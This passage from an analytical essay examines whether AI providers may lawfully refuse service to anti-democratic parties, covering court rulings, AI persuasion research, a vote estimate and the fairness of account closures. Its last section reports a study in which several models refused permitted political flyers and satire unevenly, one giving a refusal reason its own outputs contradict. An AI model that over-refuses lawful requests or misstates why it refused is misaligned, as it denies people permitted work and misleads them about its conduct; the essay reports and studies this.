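An official finding would help the provider justify a refusal. If a football club may rely on a prosecutor's pending investigation, a provider can argue that it may rely on a domestic intelligence classification, as long as it checks that the reasons are plausible. The analogy is imperfect because the prosecutor was investigating an incident at a match, whereas the intelligence agency assesses a party's ideas. A court ruling that a party works against the free democratic basic order, like the one that excluded Die Heimat from state funding, would be a far better reason than a classification or the provider's own research.

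A provider would normally have to tell the party what it was accused of and hear its reply before closing the account. In urgent cases it could suspend the account first and hear the party afterwards, for instance if it found thousands of automated messages with a false polling date going out the night before an election. A hearing about conduct is straightforward, since the party can produce its logs or name the volunteer responsible. A hearing about aims would require the company's trust and safety team to judge the party much as a court does in a ban case, though on a smaller scale.

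The AfD would probably lose a claim against a single provider that declined a custom contract or ended a standard one with proper notice. It would have a reasonable chance if all the leading providers refused it, and a better one if it asked only for an interim order before an election. Ordinary members would have the strongest claim if a provider closed their personal accounts, because the service is open to everyone and party membership is almost no guide to whether someone will misuse a chatbot.

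### Rulings in Italy, Belgium and the United Kingdom

Italian judges have disagreed about the same question in nearly identical cases. On 9 September 2019 Facebook removed the pages of two neo-fascist organisations, CasaPound and Forza Nuova. CasaPound had announced a few months earlier that it would stop contesting elections, but it still took part in politics. In December a judge in Rome ordered Facebook to restore CasaPound's page and to pay €800 for each day of delay. The judge reasoned that a movement without Facebook would have little part in political debate, so Facebook, unlike an ordinary private company, had to respect the constitution's protection of political pluralism. A panel of the same court upheld the order in April 2020.

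Between those two decisions, in February 2020, another judge in Rome rejected Forza Nuova's claim. The judge reviewed the organisation's posts and concluded that they were hate speech and that Facebook was not only entitled but obliged to remove them. The court in Rome took the same view when it decided CasaPound's case on its merits in December 2022, and CasaPound lost.

The early CasaPound ruling is the best European precedent for a party that wants access to a dominant service. It lasted three years, and its reasoning depended on how much the excluded organisation would lose. In the rulings in Facebook's favour, the judges relied mainly on what the organisations had published. That reasoning gives less support to a provider that refuses a party before it has written anything than to one that closes an account after a customer has used it to produce hate speech.

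In Belgium, Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament for the far-right party Vlaams Belang, argued that Meta had secretly reduced the reach of his Facebook page. In June 2024 the Ghent court of appeal agreed and ordered Meta to pay him about €27,000 in damages. The court found that Meta had not properly justified or explained the restriction, and criticised the automated processing of data about his political views.

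Instead of closing a party's account, an AI provider could quietly give it slower responses, a weaker model or more frequent refusals. This may look attractive because a party that doesn't notice won't complain. After the Ghent ruling, though, it looks legally riskier than an open refusal. A customer who pays for a service and secretly gets a worse one has a contract claim that doesn't depend on any theory about democracy.

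In a British employment case, a private contractor dismissed Arthur Redfearn, a bus driver in Bradford, after voters elected him as a councillor for the British National Party in 2004. His passengers were disabled people, most of them of Asian origin. Nobody had complained about his work, and his supervisor, who was also of Asian origin, had nominated him for an award. Redfearn had worked for the contractor for less than a year, too short a time to claim unfair dismissal under British law, and his claim of race discrimination failed.

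In *Redfearn v United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Redfearn by four votes to three. It held that the state had breached his freedom of association because the law gave him no way to have a judge weigh his interests against his employer's. It did not say that the employer had been wrong to dismiss him. The UK then removed the qualifying period for unfair dismissal claims by people dismissed over their political opinions or affiliation.

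Redfearn's case suggests that European states may have to give people a remedy when a private company penalises them for belonging to a lawful party. But losing a job at 56 is much more serious than losing a software subscription, and the judges stressed how hard it would be for Redfearn to find other work. The case would be most relevant if providers excluded individual members, or if employers required an AI account that a provider had denied to some of their staff.

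### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, sets detailed rules on how online services treat their users. The duties depend on the kind and size of service. All intermediary services, which transmit or store information for others, must apply the restrictions in their terms objectively, proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. Hosting services, which store what users provide, must also give reasons when they remove content or close an account. Online platforms, which publish users' content, must also offer an internal complaints procedure. The European Commission can designate platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large, and these must assess and reduce the risks they create for society.

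It is debatable whether a chatbot belongs in any of these categories, because it writes most of what the user sees, whereas the Act was written for services that carry other people's content. Parts of a chat service fit more easily. A web search feature looks like a search engine, and a gallery where users publish their own customised chatbots looks like a platform, but an API that returns text to a party's software resembles neither.

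The strictest rules are most likely to reach a frontier provider through its search feature. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to the end of September 2025, well above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

Designation would require the company to examine each year how its service affects elections, civic debate and fundamental rights. A party could use this requirement to argue that excluding it from a service with 120 million users distorts an election, while its opponents could use it to argue that serving the party does. The Act does not settle which of them is right, but the company would have to write down its reasoning and show it to auditors and regulators.

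The Act's duty to give reasons applies when a provider restricts a user because the *information the user provided* is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. A party that loses its account for generating fake news sites is covered. A party that loses its account because of its programme may not be, since nothing it typed led to the decision. Oddly, the Act would then give more protection to a customer who broke a rule than to one who broke none. A court might close this gap by reading the duty broadly, or leave it to national law, where the German cases would apply.

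### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, shows how the law can make political customers expensive to serve. Every political advertisement must carry a label stating who paid for it, how much they paid and which election or law it concerns. Anyone who uses personal data to target these ads online must get people's explicit and separate consent, and may not profile them with sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity. The rules cover messages about legislation as well as candidates, and fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

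The regulation doesn't ban political advertising, but the two largest sellers of online ads stopped selling it in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the rules applied, and said the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would end ads on elections and social issues that October, and called the requirements unworkable. Charities and trade unions that campaign on issues lost access to these ads along with the parties.

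No party could claim discrimination, because both companies turned all of them away. The effects were still uneven, because a new party often relies on advertising to introduce itself, while a well-known party with a large following can reach people without paying. Losing paid reach also gave parties another reason to produce large amounts of unpaid content, which AI makes much cheaper.

A legislature that tried to force AI providers to serve every lawful party should expect a similar response. If serving parties meant hearings, audits and the threat of large fines, a company could decide to exclude them all. Under the German stadium test, that would be easier to defend than refusing the AfD alone. The AfD, the Greens and any new party would then be treated equally, but all of them would have to find AI tools elsewhere.

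The regulation may also apply directly to AI providers. It covers companies that prepare political advertisements for payment as well as those that publish them, although it exempts purely ancillary services. An agency that designs a campaign poster is covered. Whether a company is covered when its model wrote the slogan probably depends on how closely the company was involved, so a provider is more likely to be covered for a custom campaign tool than for a general subscription.

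### The United States

American constitutional law restricts governments and leaves private companies free to choose their customers unless a statute limits that choice. The main federal statute on access to businesses forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion and national origin, but not by politics. A company's lawyers would argue that the First Amendment protects some refusals, because the government may not force people to express views they reject.

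In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court considered two state laws that restricted content moderation by social media companies. Florida's law prohibited large platforms from removing candidates for office, which is close to a duty to serve every party, and Texas's law prohibited removing posts because of their viewpoint. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full scope. But the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not interfere with that selection merely to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

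The majority in Moody v. NetChoice left open how the Florida and Texas social media laws would apply to functions such as direct messages, where a company makes fewer editorial choices. Selling access to an AI model resembles a news feed even less. A provider has a plausible First Amendment claim when it declines to have its model write a party's speech, as long as the courts regard the model's output as the company's expression. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A First Amendment claim is harder to make when the provider refuses to help with a party's bookkeeping.

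Some local laws protect political affiliation. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act prohibits businesses open to the public from denying people service because they belong to or endorse a political party. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim under the act against Google, Facebook and other companies, because it read the law as covering only physical places. The District has since extended the act to businesses that serve people in the District but have no premises there. Seattle has a similar rule for political ideology.

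These laws apply directly to a provider that refuses party members in Washington, where the national parties have their headquarters. The member doesn't have to show that the service is essential or has no substitutes. The provider's best defence would be *303 Creative v Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. That decision protects a business that creates something expressive for a particular customer, so it would cover a custom campaign tool far better than a standard subscription.

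## Whether refusal would weaken the party

A provider that may lawfully refuse a party still needs a reason to do so. If the reason is to protect democracy, refusal has to weaken the party. For that to happen, the party must be using frontier models, the use must bring it votes or power, and the tools it could use instead must be worse. Any sympathy the party gains from being refused must also help it less than losing the models hurts it.

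### How much parties use AI

The fullest count of AI-generated images and videos in party posts comes from the German federal election of February 2025. Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, collected 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts that 37 parties published in the last four weeks of the campaign. Trained coders checked the images and videos that detection software had flagged, and confirmed AI use in 945 posts, 1.4% of the total. The AfD published 497 of these, 7.0% of its output, while no other large party exceeded about 1%. The software missed some AI images, so the true figures are probably higher.

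Some small parties relied on AI much more. The Partei des Fortschritts (Party of Progress) used it most, in 56% of its posts, followed by Die Heimat, the former NPD, with 52% (39 of 75). Even with this heavy use of image generators, Die Heimat published fewer than three posts a day, while the AfD published more than 7,000 posts in the same period. This is evidence against the argument that AI could supply what the NPD lacked, but it doesn't settle the matter, because image generators can't do the work of running a branch office.

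The AfD also used AI differently from its large rivals. About 81% of its AI visuals looked like real photographs, and only 4% carried a label, against 37% for the other large parties. It showed ordinary citizens and criminals more often. EDMO's *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* describes a typical contrast between threatening dark-skinned men and a blond child among Christmas lights, an allusion to the December 2024 attack on Magdeburg's Christmas market. Before the 2024 European elections, the AfD politician Maximilian Krah put AI images on the covers of 28 TikTok videos. The videos drew more than 1.3 million views, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025). ISD found 102 AI-generated music videos and three fictitious female "influencers" in its sample of German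 far-right posts.

Sizoo, Che and colleagues point out in *Why have far-right parties emerged as disproportionate adopters of generative AI?* that France's National Rally and Italy's Lega have used AI images in much the same way since 2024. They consider this surprising because most research finds that language models lean left. One explanation they discuss is that new parties with little money and little support in the press gain most from cheap content.

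In the United States, outsiders again use AI more. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, gathered the websites, emails and X posts of candidates from a list of 12,977 who ran between 2023 and 2025. Their detection tools flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images, and incumbents' campaigns scored about 20% lower than challengers'. The tools found no AI content from 48% of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI. These candidates mostly paid for services that help with outreach or logistics, and 14 had paid OpenAI directly.

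The spending reports matter because refusal would cut off this kind of hidden work. Counting images reveals little about it, and an image may come from Midjourney or from a generator on somebody's own computer, which a refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic would not affect. The first condition clearly holds for the AfD, since Alternita runs on frontier models, but nobody outside most other parties knows whether it holds for them.

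### From use to votes

AI images seem to attract attention. Kruschinski and Votta found that posts with AI visuals drew about 34% more likes, comments and shares than other posts, and that small parties gained no more than large ones. The AfD used AI in 7% of its posts, so if the images caused the whole difference, they would have raised its total engagement by about 2.4%. Far-right parties got roughly seven times the engagement of centre-left parties, a much bigger difference, although the margin of error on that figure is enormous.

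The AfD roughly doubled its vote share in the same election, from 10.4% in 2021 to 20.6%, according to Democracy Reporting International. That is not evidence that AI won the votes, because the party's rise has many other explanations and it was already strong on social media before image generators existed.

The better evidence on persuasion comes from experiments with chatbots. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points more than the control group. With the most persuasive combination of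 model, prompt and training, the estimate rose to 15.9 points.

A conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. OpenAI forbids both tailored mass messages and public campaign chatbots, and these results suggest that the chatbots are much more persuasive.

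People were persuaded by the number of facts, or apparent facts, that the model gave. The best prompt told it to give a lot of information. But the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be the least accurate, and in the most persuasive conditions about 30% of the claims were wrong.

A second set of experiments, published in *Nature* the same month, used real elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to Polskie Radio, the Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, although other reports put the second figure nearer 1.5. Polskie Radio also reports that the effects were roughly four times those of video advertisements in earlier American experiments. The bots had larger effects in Canada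 and Poland. Nature Asia cautions that the results may not carry over to a real campaign, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with opponents who included four world champion debaters and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them. The AI out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI was also better at raising money. When people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. A party would want to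 raise money this way, but few of the people it targets will feel about it as they do about a children's charity.

The effects fade, however. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after about a month in the 2025 experiments in *Science*, and about a third in those in *Nature*. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

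None of these studies measured votes, and all of them paid people to take part in the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that this skips the hardest part of persuasion, which is getting voters to pay attention. Including the cost of attracting voters, they estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They also thought ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale. Their chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but newer models have since surpassed advertisements. The cost of using a chatbot may therefore have fallen, though campaigns would still have to get voters' attention.

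There are two further reasons for caution. First, Kalla and David Broockman had earlier pooled field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate. Second, voters who open a party's chatbot, such as the AfD's, know it is partisan, which may make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports experiments in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and was less successful when they thought it was biased. Merely telling people that they were talking to an AI made no difference in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

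So the second condition holds only in part. A long conversation with a frontier model can change what people think, and some of the change lasts. But it isn't clear that many undecided voters would have such a conversation with a party's bot, or that it would change their vote.

### What a party could use instead

If one provider refuses, the party loses the difference between that provider's model and the next best. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9. On the minimum wage, the figures were 15.9 and 14.1. A party that had to switch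 from Claude to Gemini would have lost 7% of the effect on the first issue and 11% on the second, and both gaps are within the margin of error. Every model in that experiment persuaded people more than the campaign advertisement did, and every model agreed to do the persuading each time.

These models are more than a year old, and the ranking may have changed. The general point probably still holds, because several companies sell models of similar quality.

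If all the leading providers refuse, the party has to use open-weight models. In late 2026 the best of these are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. That gap hardly matters for most campaign work, because good models could translate a leaflet, answer a constituent or summarise a poll well before this year. It matters more for long, complicated jobs, such as building a canvassing system from scratch or leaving an AI agent to run a whole operation. The party would also need somebody to set up the hardware, or a hosting company willing to serve it.

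Persuasion doesn't seem to need the largest models either. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The strongest unmodified model in their experiments, a later GPT-4o, reached 11.8, so the small model with this addition had roughly three quarters of its effect.

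This method takes more resources than it seems to. The model that did the choosing was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's own service on more than 56,000 conversations. A party that OpenAI had turned away would need a replacement for that model as well as the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues think that even people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way, and they are probably right in the long run, but in their experiment the small open model relied on a large closed one.

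Smaller models also did well in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), where two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with 32 billion parameters, were among the best persuaders. But the "voter" in that test was another AI model, so the result is better evidence of how models persuade each other than of how they persuade people.

The experiments with expert persuaders support the same conclusion for a different reason. The AI wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. If most of the advantage comes from writing a great deal very quickly, any decent model on a fast machine has it.

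A party that had to switch to a weaker model might persuade nearly as many people and also misinform more of them. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same training, the smaller ones made more false claims. In their later study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones.

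### What exclusion does to a party's support

Nobody has studied how voters react when an AI company turns away a party. The closest evidence comes from party bans, prosecutions, political isolation and the removal of accounts from social media. All of these except some account removals are much harsher than losing a software subscription, so voters would probably react less strongly to a refusal.

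Spain's Supreme Court dissolved the Basque party Batasuna in March 2003. Batasuna's movement had won 10% of the vote and seven seats in the 2001 regional election. In 2005 it told supporters to vote for an obscure communist party that the courts had not banned, and that party won 12% and nine seats. By 2009 the courts had blocked this option too, and about 100,000 people cast spoiled ballots. With no deputies from the movement in the regional parliament, parties opposed to Basque nationalism had a majority and elected a Socialist premier. The ban therefore worked for one election, after the courts had also blocked the movement's substitutes. The armed group ETA gave up violence in 2011, and the movement's heirs returned to elections as part of a coalition, EH Bildu. In 2024 EH Bildu won 27 seats, as many as the Basque Nationalist Party, which has led most Basque governments.

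In April 2004 a court in Ghent, Belgium, convicted three associations that belonged to the far-right Vlaams Blok of breaking the law against racism. Two months later the party won 24% in the Flemish regional election, up from about 15% five years before. When the highest court upheld the verdict in November, the party dissolved itself and began again as Vlaams Belang, with much the same leaders and a milder programme. Its vote fell to 15% in 2009 and 6% in 2014, when a more moderate nationalist party took many of its supporters, and then recovered to 23% in 2024. The party campaigned on the claim that it was being persecuted, and sympathy may have won it votes in June 2004. But it had already been growing for years, and one election can't show how much of the gain came from sympathy.

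*The Good, the Bad and the Voter* (2015), a study of the Netherlands by Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese, comes closer to isolating the effect. It examines support for Geert Wilders's party before and after a court ordered his prosecution for hate speech in 2009, and estimates that the order raised support by one to five percentage points among people who moderately favoured the assimilation of minorities. However, a cancelled software contract may get only a day or two of news coverage, compared with months on the front page for a criminal case against a party leader.

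Isolation by other parties has had mixed results. Other Flemish parties have refused to govern with Vlaams Blok or its successor since around 1990, and the party has both grown and shrunk in that time. All the established German parties refuse to work with the AfD, which has still grown. Van Spanje and Nan Dirk de Graaf's *How Established Parties Reduce Other Parties' Electoral Support* (2018) compared elections in 15 countries and found that rivals who copied an outsider party's policies took votes from it only if they also refused to cooperate with it. On that evidence, isolation weakens a party when its voters can get some of what they want from another party, which an AI company cannot arrange.

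Removals from social media look more effective. When Twitter banned three prominent figures, including the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, posts about them fell by roughly 92%, according to Jhaver and colleagues (2021). *Disrupting Hate* (2023), by Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, researchers at Facebook's owner, Meta, examines six occasions on which Facebook removed the leading members of hate organisations. It found that the organisations' audiences then saw and produced less hateful content. The people closest to the removed members reacted angrily at first, but this wore off.

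These results don't transfer well to AI, because they come from taking away an audience. A party that loses access to Claude keeps its followers and can tell them about the refusal. The AfD topped the daily ranking of party hashtags on TikTok throughout the campaign for Germany's February 2025 election, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election*. A party with that reach could publicise a refusal within an hour.

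### An estimate in votes

The four conditions together give an estimate of how many votes refusal would take from the party on balance. It is the number of people the party's AI would have reached, times the lasting shift per person, times the share of the effect that substitutes can't replace, minus the votes the party gains through sympathy.

Suppose the invented party that would disenfranchise naturalised citizens, in the version that has 40% of the vote in one state, gets 50,000 of the state's million voters to have a real conversation with its chatbot. That is already ambitious, since at 14 minutes each, the median in the 2026 experiments, the conversations would take more than 11,000 hours of voters' time.

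I assume a lasting shift of 2 points, close to the 1.9 that remained after ten months. I count each point as one vote per 100 people reached, which is generous, because most people who move two points on a 100-point scale vote the same way anyway. I also assume that substitutes can't replace 10% of the effect if one provider refuses, based on the gaps between Claude and Gemini, and 25% if all the leading providers refuse, based on the comparison between the tuned Llama and GPT-4o.

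To estimate how many votes the party would gain from sympathy, suppose 300,000 voters hear about the refusal and one in 1,000 of them switches to the party because of it. Unlike the other figures, this rate isn't based on a study.

| Scenario | People reached | Lasting shift | Irreplaceable share | Votes prevented | Sympathy votes | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider refuses | 50,000 | 2 points | 10% | 100 | 300 | −200 |
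| All leading providers refuse | 50,000 | 2 points | 25% | 250 | 300 | −50 |
| All refuse, and the conversations take place in the last month | 50,000 | 4 points | 25% | 500 | 300 | +200 |
| All refuse, with ten times the reach | 500,000 | 2 points | 25% | 2,500 | 300 | +2,200 |
| All refuse, and one in 100 switches | 50,000 | 2 points | 25% | 250 | 3,000 | −2,750 |
| All refuse, and nobody switches | 50,000 | 2 points | 25% | 250 | 0 | +250 |

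Whether refusal weakens or strengthens the party depends on the sympathy rate, the share of people who hear about the refusal and switch to the party because of it. If a single provider refuses, the refusal backfires when that rate exceeds one in 3,000. If all the leading providers refuse, the threshold is one in 1,200. Changing the other assumptions can raise the threshold, but not enough for anyone to be confident that the sympathy rate would stay below it, unless the party's chatbot reaches half the electorate. Even then the threshold would be one in 120, and the lowest of the Dutch estimates, one percentage point, would exceed that if it applied to everyone who heard the news.

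An ordinary survey could not show which side of the line the true rate is on. A simple experiment with two groups would need more than five million people in each, five times the number of voters in the state, to reliably detect a change of one voter in 1,200. Providers who say their refusal will reduce the party's vote are therefore guessing, as are critics who say it will increase the vote.

The amounts are also tiny, less than a quarter of a seat in every row of the table. In a state parliament with 83 seats, like Saxony-Anhalt's, one seat represents about 12,000 of the million votes. OpenAI already forbids campaign chatbots that talk to the public, so if it refused the party altogether, it would deprive the party of even fewer votes than the table assumes.

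The share of people who become supporters after hearing about a refusal might also differ by party. A large party gains little from one more story about itself, while a party with 1% of the vote may never have had so much free publicity. If the small party's chatbot would have reached only 5,000 people, refusal by all the leading providers prevents 25 votes. If 50,000 people hear about the refusal and one in 2,000 becomes a supporter, that cancels out the effect. But the publicity might hurt a party that campaigns through front groups, as the NPD's open involvement did in Schneeberg.

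This calculation covers only persuasion by chatbot. AI also saves staff time, which a party can use elsewhere. If the staff talk to voters instead, the lasting effect per conversation is probably even smaller than a chatbot's, judging by the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments. If they find candidates, keep local branches running or raise money, the gain could be larger, but there is no good way to quantify it. Saving staff time is the most plausible way AI could help a weak party, but it is also the use with the best substitutes, because bookkeeping and correspondence don't need a frontier model.

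Repeated use could also change the estimate. The experiments measured the effects of only one or a few conversations. Someone who starts asking a party's chatbot about the news every morning might hold very different views after a year, or might get bored after a week. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. If parties build assistants that people use daily, they would reach more people and have a larger lasting effect on their views, and the estimate would need to be redone.

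The effect of refusal depends on timing more than any of the averages suggest. A party that loses its provider a year before an election can rebuild its tools on another model, but one that loses it three weeks before may be left with broken canvassing software, idle volunteers and no time to fix either. Refusal would do the most damage to the campaign in those last weeks, but that is also when German courts are most likely to order a provider to restore service and when the party's complaint would reach the most people.

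## Whether providers can decide fairly

Refusing service to a party is unfair if the company got the facts wrong, hid its reasons or spared another party with the same aims, even if the refusal loses the party only a few hundred votes. Germany has a slow and demanding procedure for banning parties to stop the state from making these mistakes, whereas AI companies close accounts under rules written mainly to stop spam and fraud.

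### A party ban and an account closure

| | German party ban | Closure of an AI account |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Federal government, Bundestag or Bundesrat | The provider, often after an automated flag |
| Who decides | Constitutional judges, by at least six votes | The provider's staff or software |
| Evidence | Public statements and acts that the party can contest | Mostly the customer's own prompts and account data |
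| Hearing | Before the decision, in open court | Not required beforehand |
| Reasons | A published judgment | A private notice, often brief |
| Appeal | Strasbourg | The provider itself, then the ordinary courts |

Germany's constitutional court cannot open a party ban case itself, according to *Procedural Fairness in a Militant Democracy*. Others must apply, and a state government may do so if the party operates only in its territory, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Party ban*. The judges first review the application on paper and can reject a weak one before the main proceedings, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings Concerning the Prohibition of Political Parties*.

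The NPD used its procedural rights fully in the second case. It challenged several judges for bias and asked for an order releasing public money to pay its lawyers. The court refused the order but pointed the party towards legal aid. Over three days in March 2016, the judges heard two party officials, a former party chairman and outside experts. They rejected an anonymised list of party leaders' criminal convictions, so the Bundesrat had to resubmit it with names. The court could then request the files in 54 of the 57 cases. The judges would also have excluded any evidence that might have come from informants.

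The Federal Constitutional Court justified these demands on the ground that the hearing may be a party's last chance to present itself as loyal to the constitution. Losing a software account is far less serious, so a provider can reasonably use a simpler procedure. But the provider still needs some way to discover its mistakes, and it has few when it closes an account. Anthropic and OpenAI both let users appeal, but each company hears the appeals against its own decisions. Anthropic also publishes totals of banned accounts, appeals and reversals. Outsiders can learn from these figures whether appeals ever succeed, but not whether two parties got the same treatment.

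During a ban case, the state may not spy on the party's legal strategy, but a provider that reviewed a party's prompts to establish its aims could read its draft speeches, its internal disputes and perhaps its lawyers' letters. Checking prompts for signs of fake accounts is part of enforcing a usage rule, but searching them for proof of a party's ideology would be closer to the work of an intelligence service.

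### Nigel Farage and Coutts

The best-documented case of a company weighing a politician's views is the decision by Coutts, a British private bank, to drop Nigel Farage as a customer. Farage had campaigned for Brexit and became leader of Reform UK in 2024. No court has found him or his party anti-democratic, so the case is relevant only for how the bank decided.

Coutts began reviewing Nigel Farage as a client after press reports in 2022 about his comments on Black Lives Matter and his alleged links to Russia. On 17 November its committee on reputational risk considered a paper that asked to keep him, subject to annual reviews. The paper noted that he faced no charge and no regulatory censure, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Revealed*. The committee decided to drop him once his mortgage ended. The minutes, which Coutts later had to give him, record that his views were "at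 odds with our position as an inclusive organisation", but also that this was "not a political decision" and that the bank would end the relationship on commercial grounds.

Coutts told Farage by telephone and letter on 14 April 2023 that it was closing his accounts. The letters gave no reasons because staff had mistakenly used the template for financial crime. He objected by email five days later, and a manager explained the decision by telephone at the end of the month. The bank did not log his email as a complaint until August. NatWest, which owns Coutts, offered him an ordinary account on 29 June, the day he went public, although in April the head of its retail risk committee had said that it would turn him down if he applied.

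Farage used his right under data protection law to see what the bank held about him, and so learned what the committee had discussed. He received 40 pages in July and published them. By then the BBC had reported that the closure was for commercial reasons, and NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted she was the source of the inaccurate story, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Farage and NatWest agree to settle debanking dispute*. Rose resigned, and the head of Coutts also left, according to Quartz.

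Travers Smith (2023), the law firm NatWest hired to investigate, concluded that the decision was lawful and "predominantly a commercial decision". The bank was losing money on Farage, partly because high-risk customers cost more to monitor, and the lawyers thought it highly probable that the bank would have kept him if the account had covered its costs. They found that his public statements had supported the decision but not determined it, and they found no evidence that Brexit or his party had played any part. But they also found that the bank had referred his case to the committee because of its reputation, and that money had not mattered at that stage.

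The lawyers had full access to documents and staff, and they were right that a paper written for a committee is not a record of why its members voted. But the bank's owner chose and paid them, and they reconstructed the committee's motives partly from interviews held months after a scandal. The minutes mention both Farage's views and the cost. An outsider cannot tell which came first, and neither could Farage, because the letter he received contained no reasons.

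The lawyers still found that Coutts had treated him unfairly overall, because of its silence, the mishandled complaint and the leak. They recommended that the group review its policies on giving written reasons, train staff to recognise complaints and reassess the role of its corporate "Purpose". The financial regulator, the FCA, said the report pointed to potential breaches of its rules. NatWest apologised and settled on confidential terms, as the BBC's *Farage and NatWest settle dispute over bank account closure* reported. For contracts made since late April 2026, Britain requires banks to give most customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing their accounts.

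A party would find it harder than Farage did to learn why a provider had turned it away. European data protection law gives individuals, but not organisations, a right to their data. The party's chairman could ask for material about himself, but the provider could withhold its analysis of the party's programme. A party with 300 members would also lack the fame that let Farage make the bank reverse course within hours.

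### What ten models wrote about ten governments

A provider can also treat political customers unequally without anyone at the company deciding to. The Oversight Board, which rules on content disputes at Meta, published evidence of this in July 2026. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, reports tests run that March on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

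The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. They used seven prompts, each repeated five times. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two concerned violence against the authorities. They sent every request in English from Australia, where criticising any of these governments is legal.

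On average the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
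| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The legal setting made no significant difference to how the models responded to the other prompts. The models declined 41% of requests for an opinion in both groups and more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused to write any against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince, and some of its refusals included the claim that it did not write such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. A party that asks a chatbot why it refused to write a leaflet may therefore get a confident answer that matches none of the company's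 rules.

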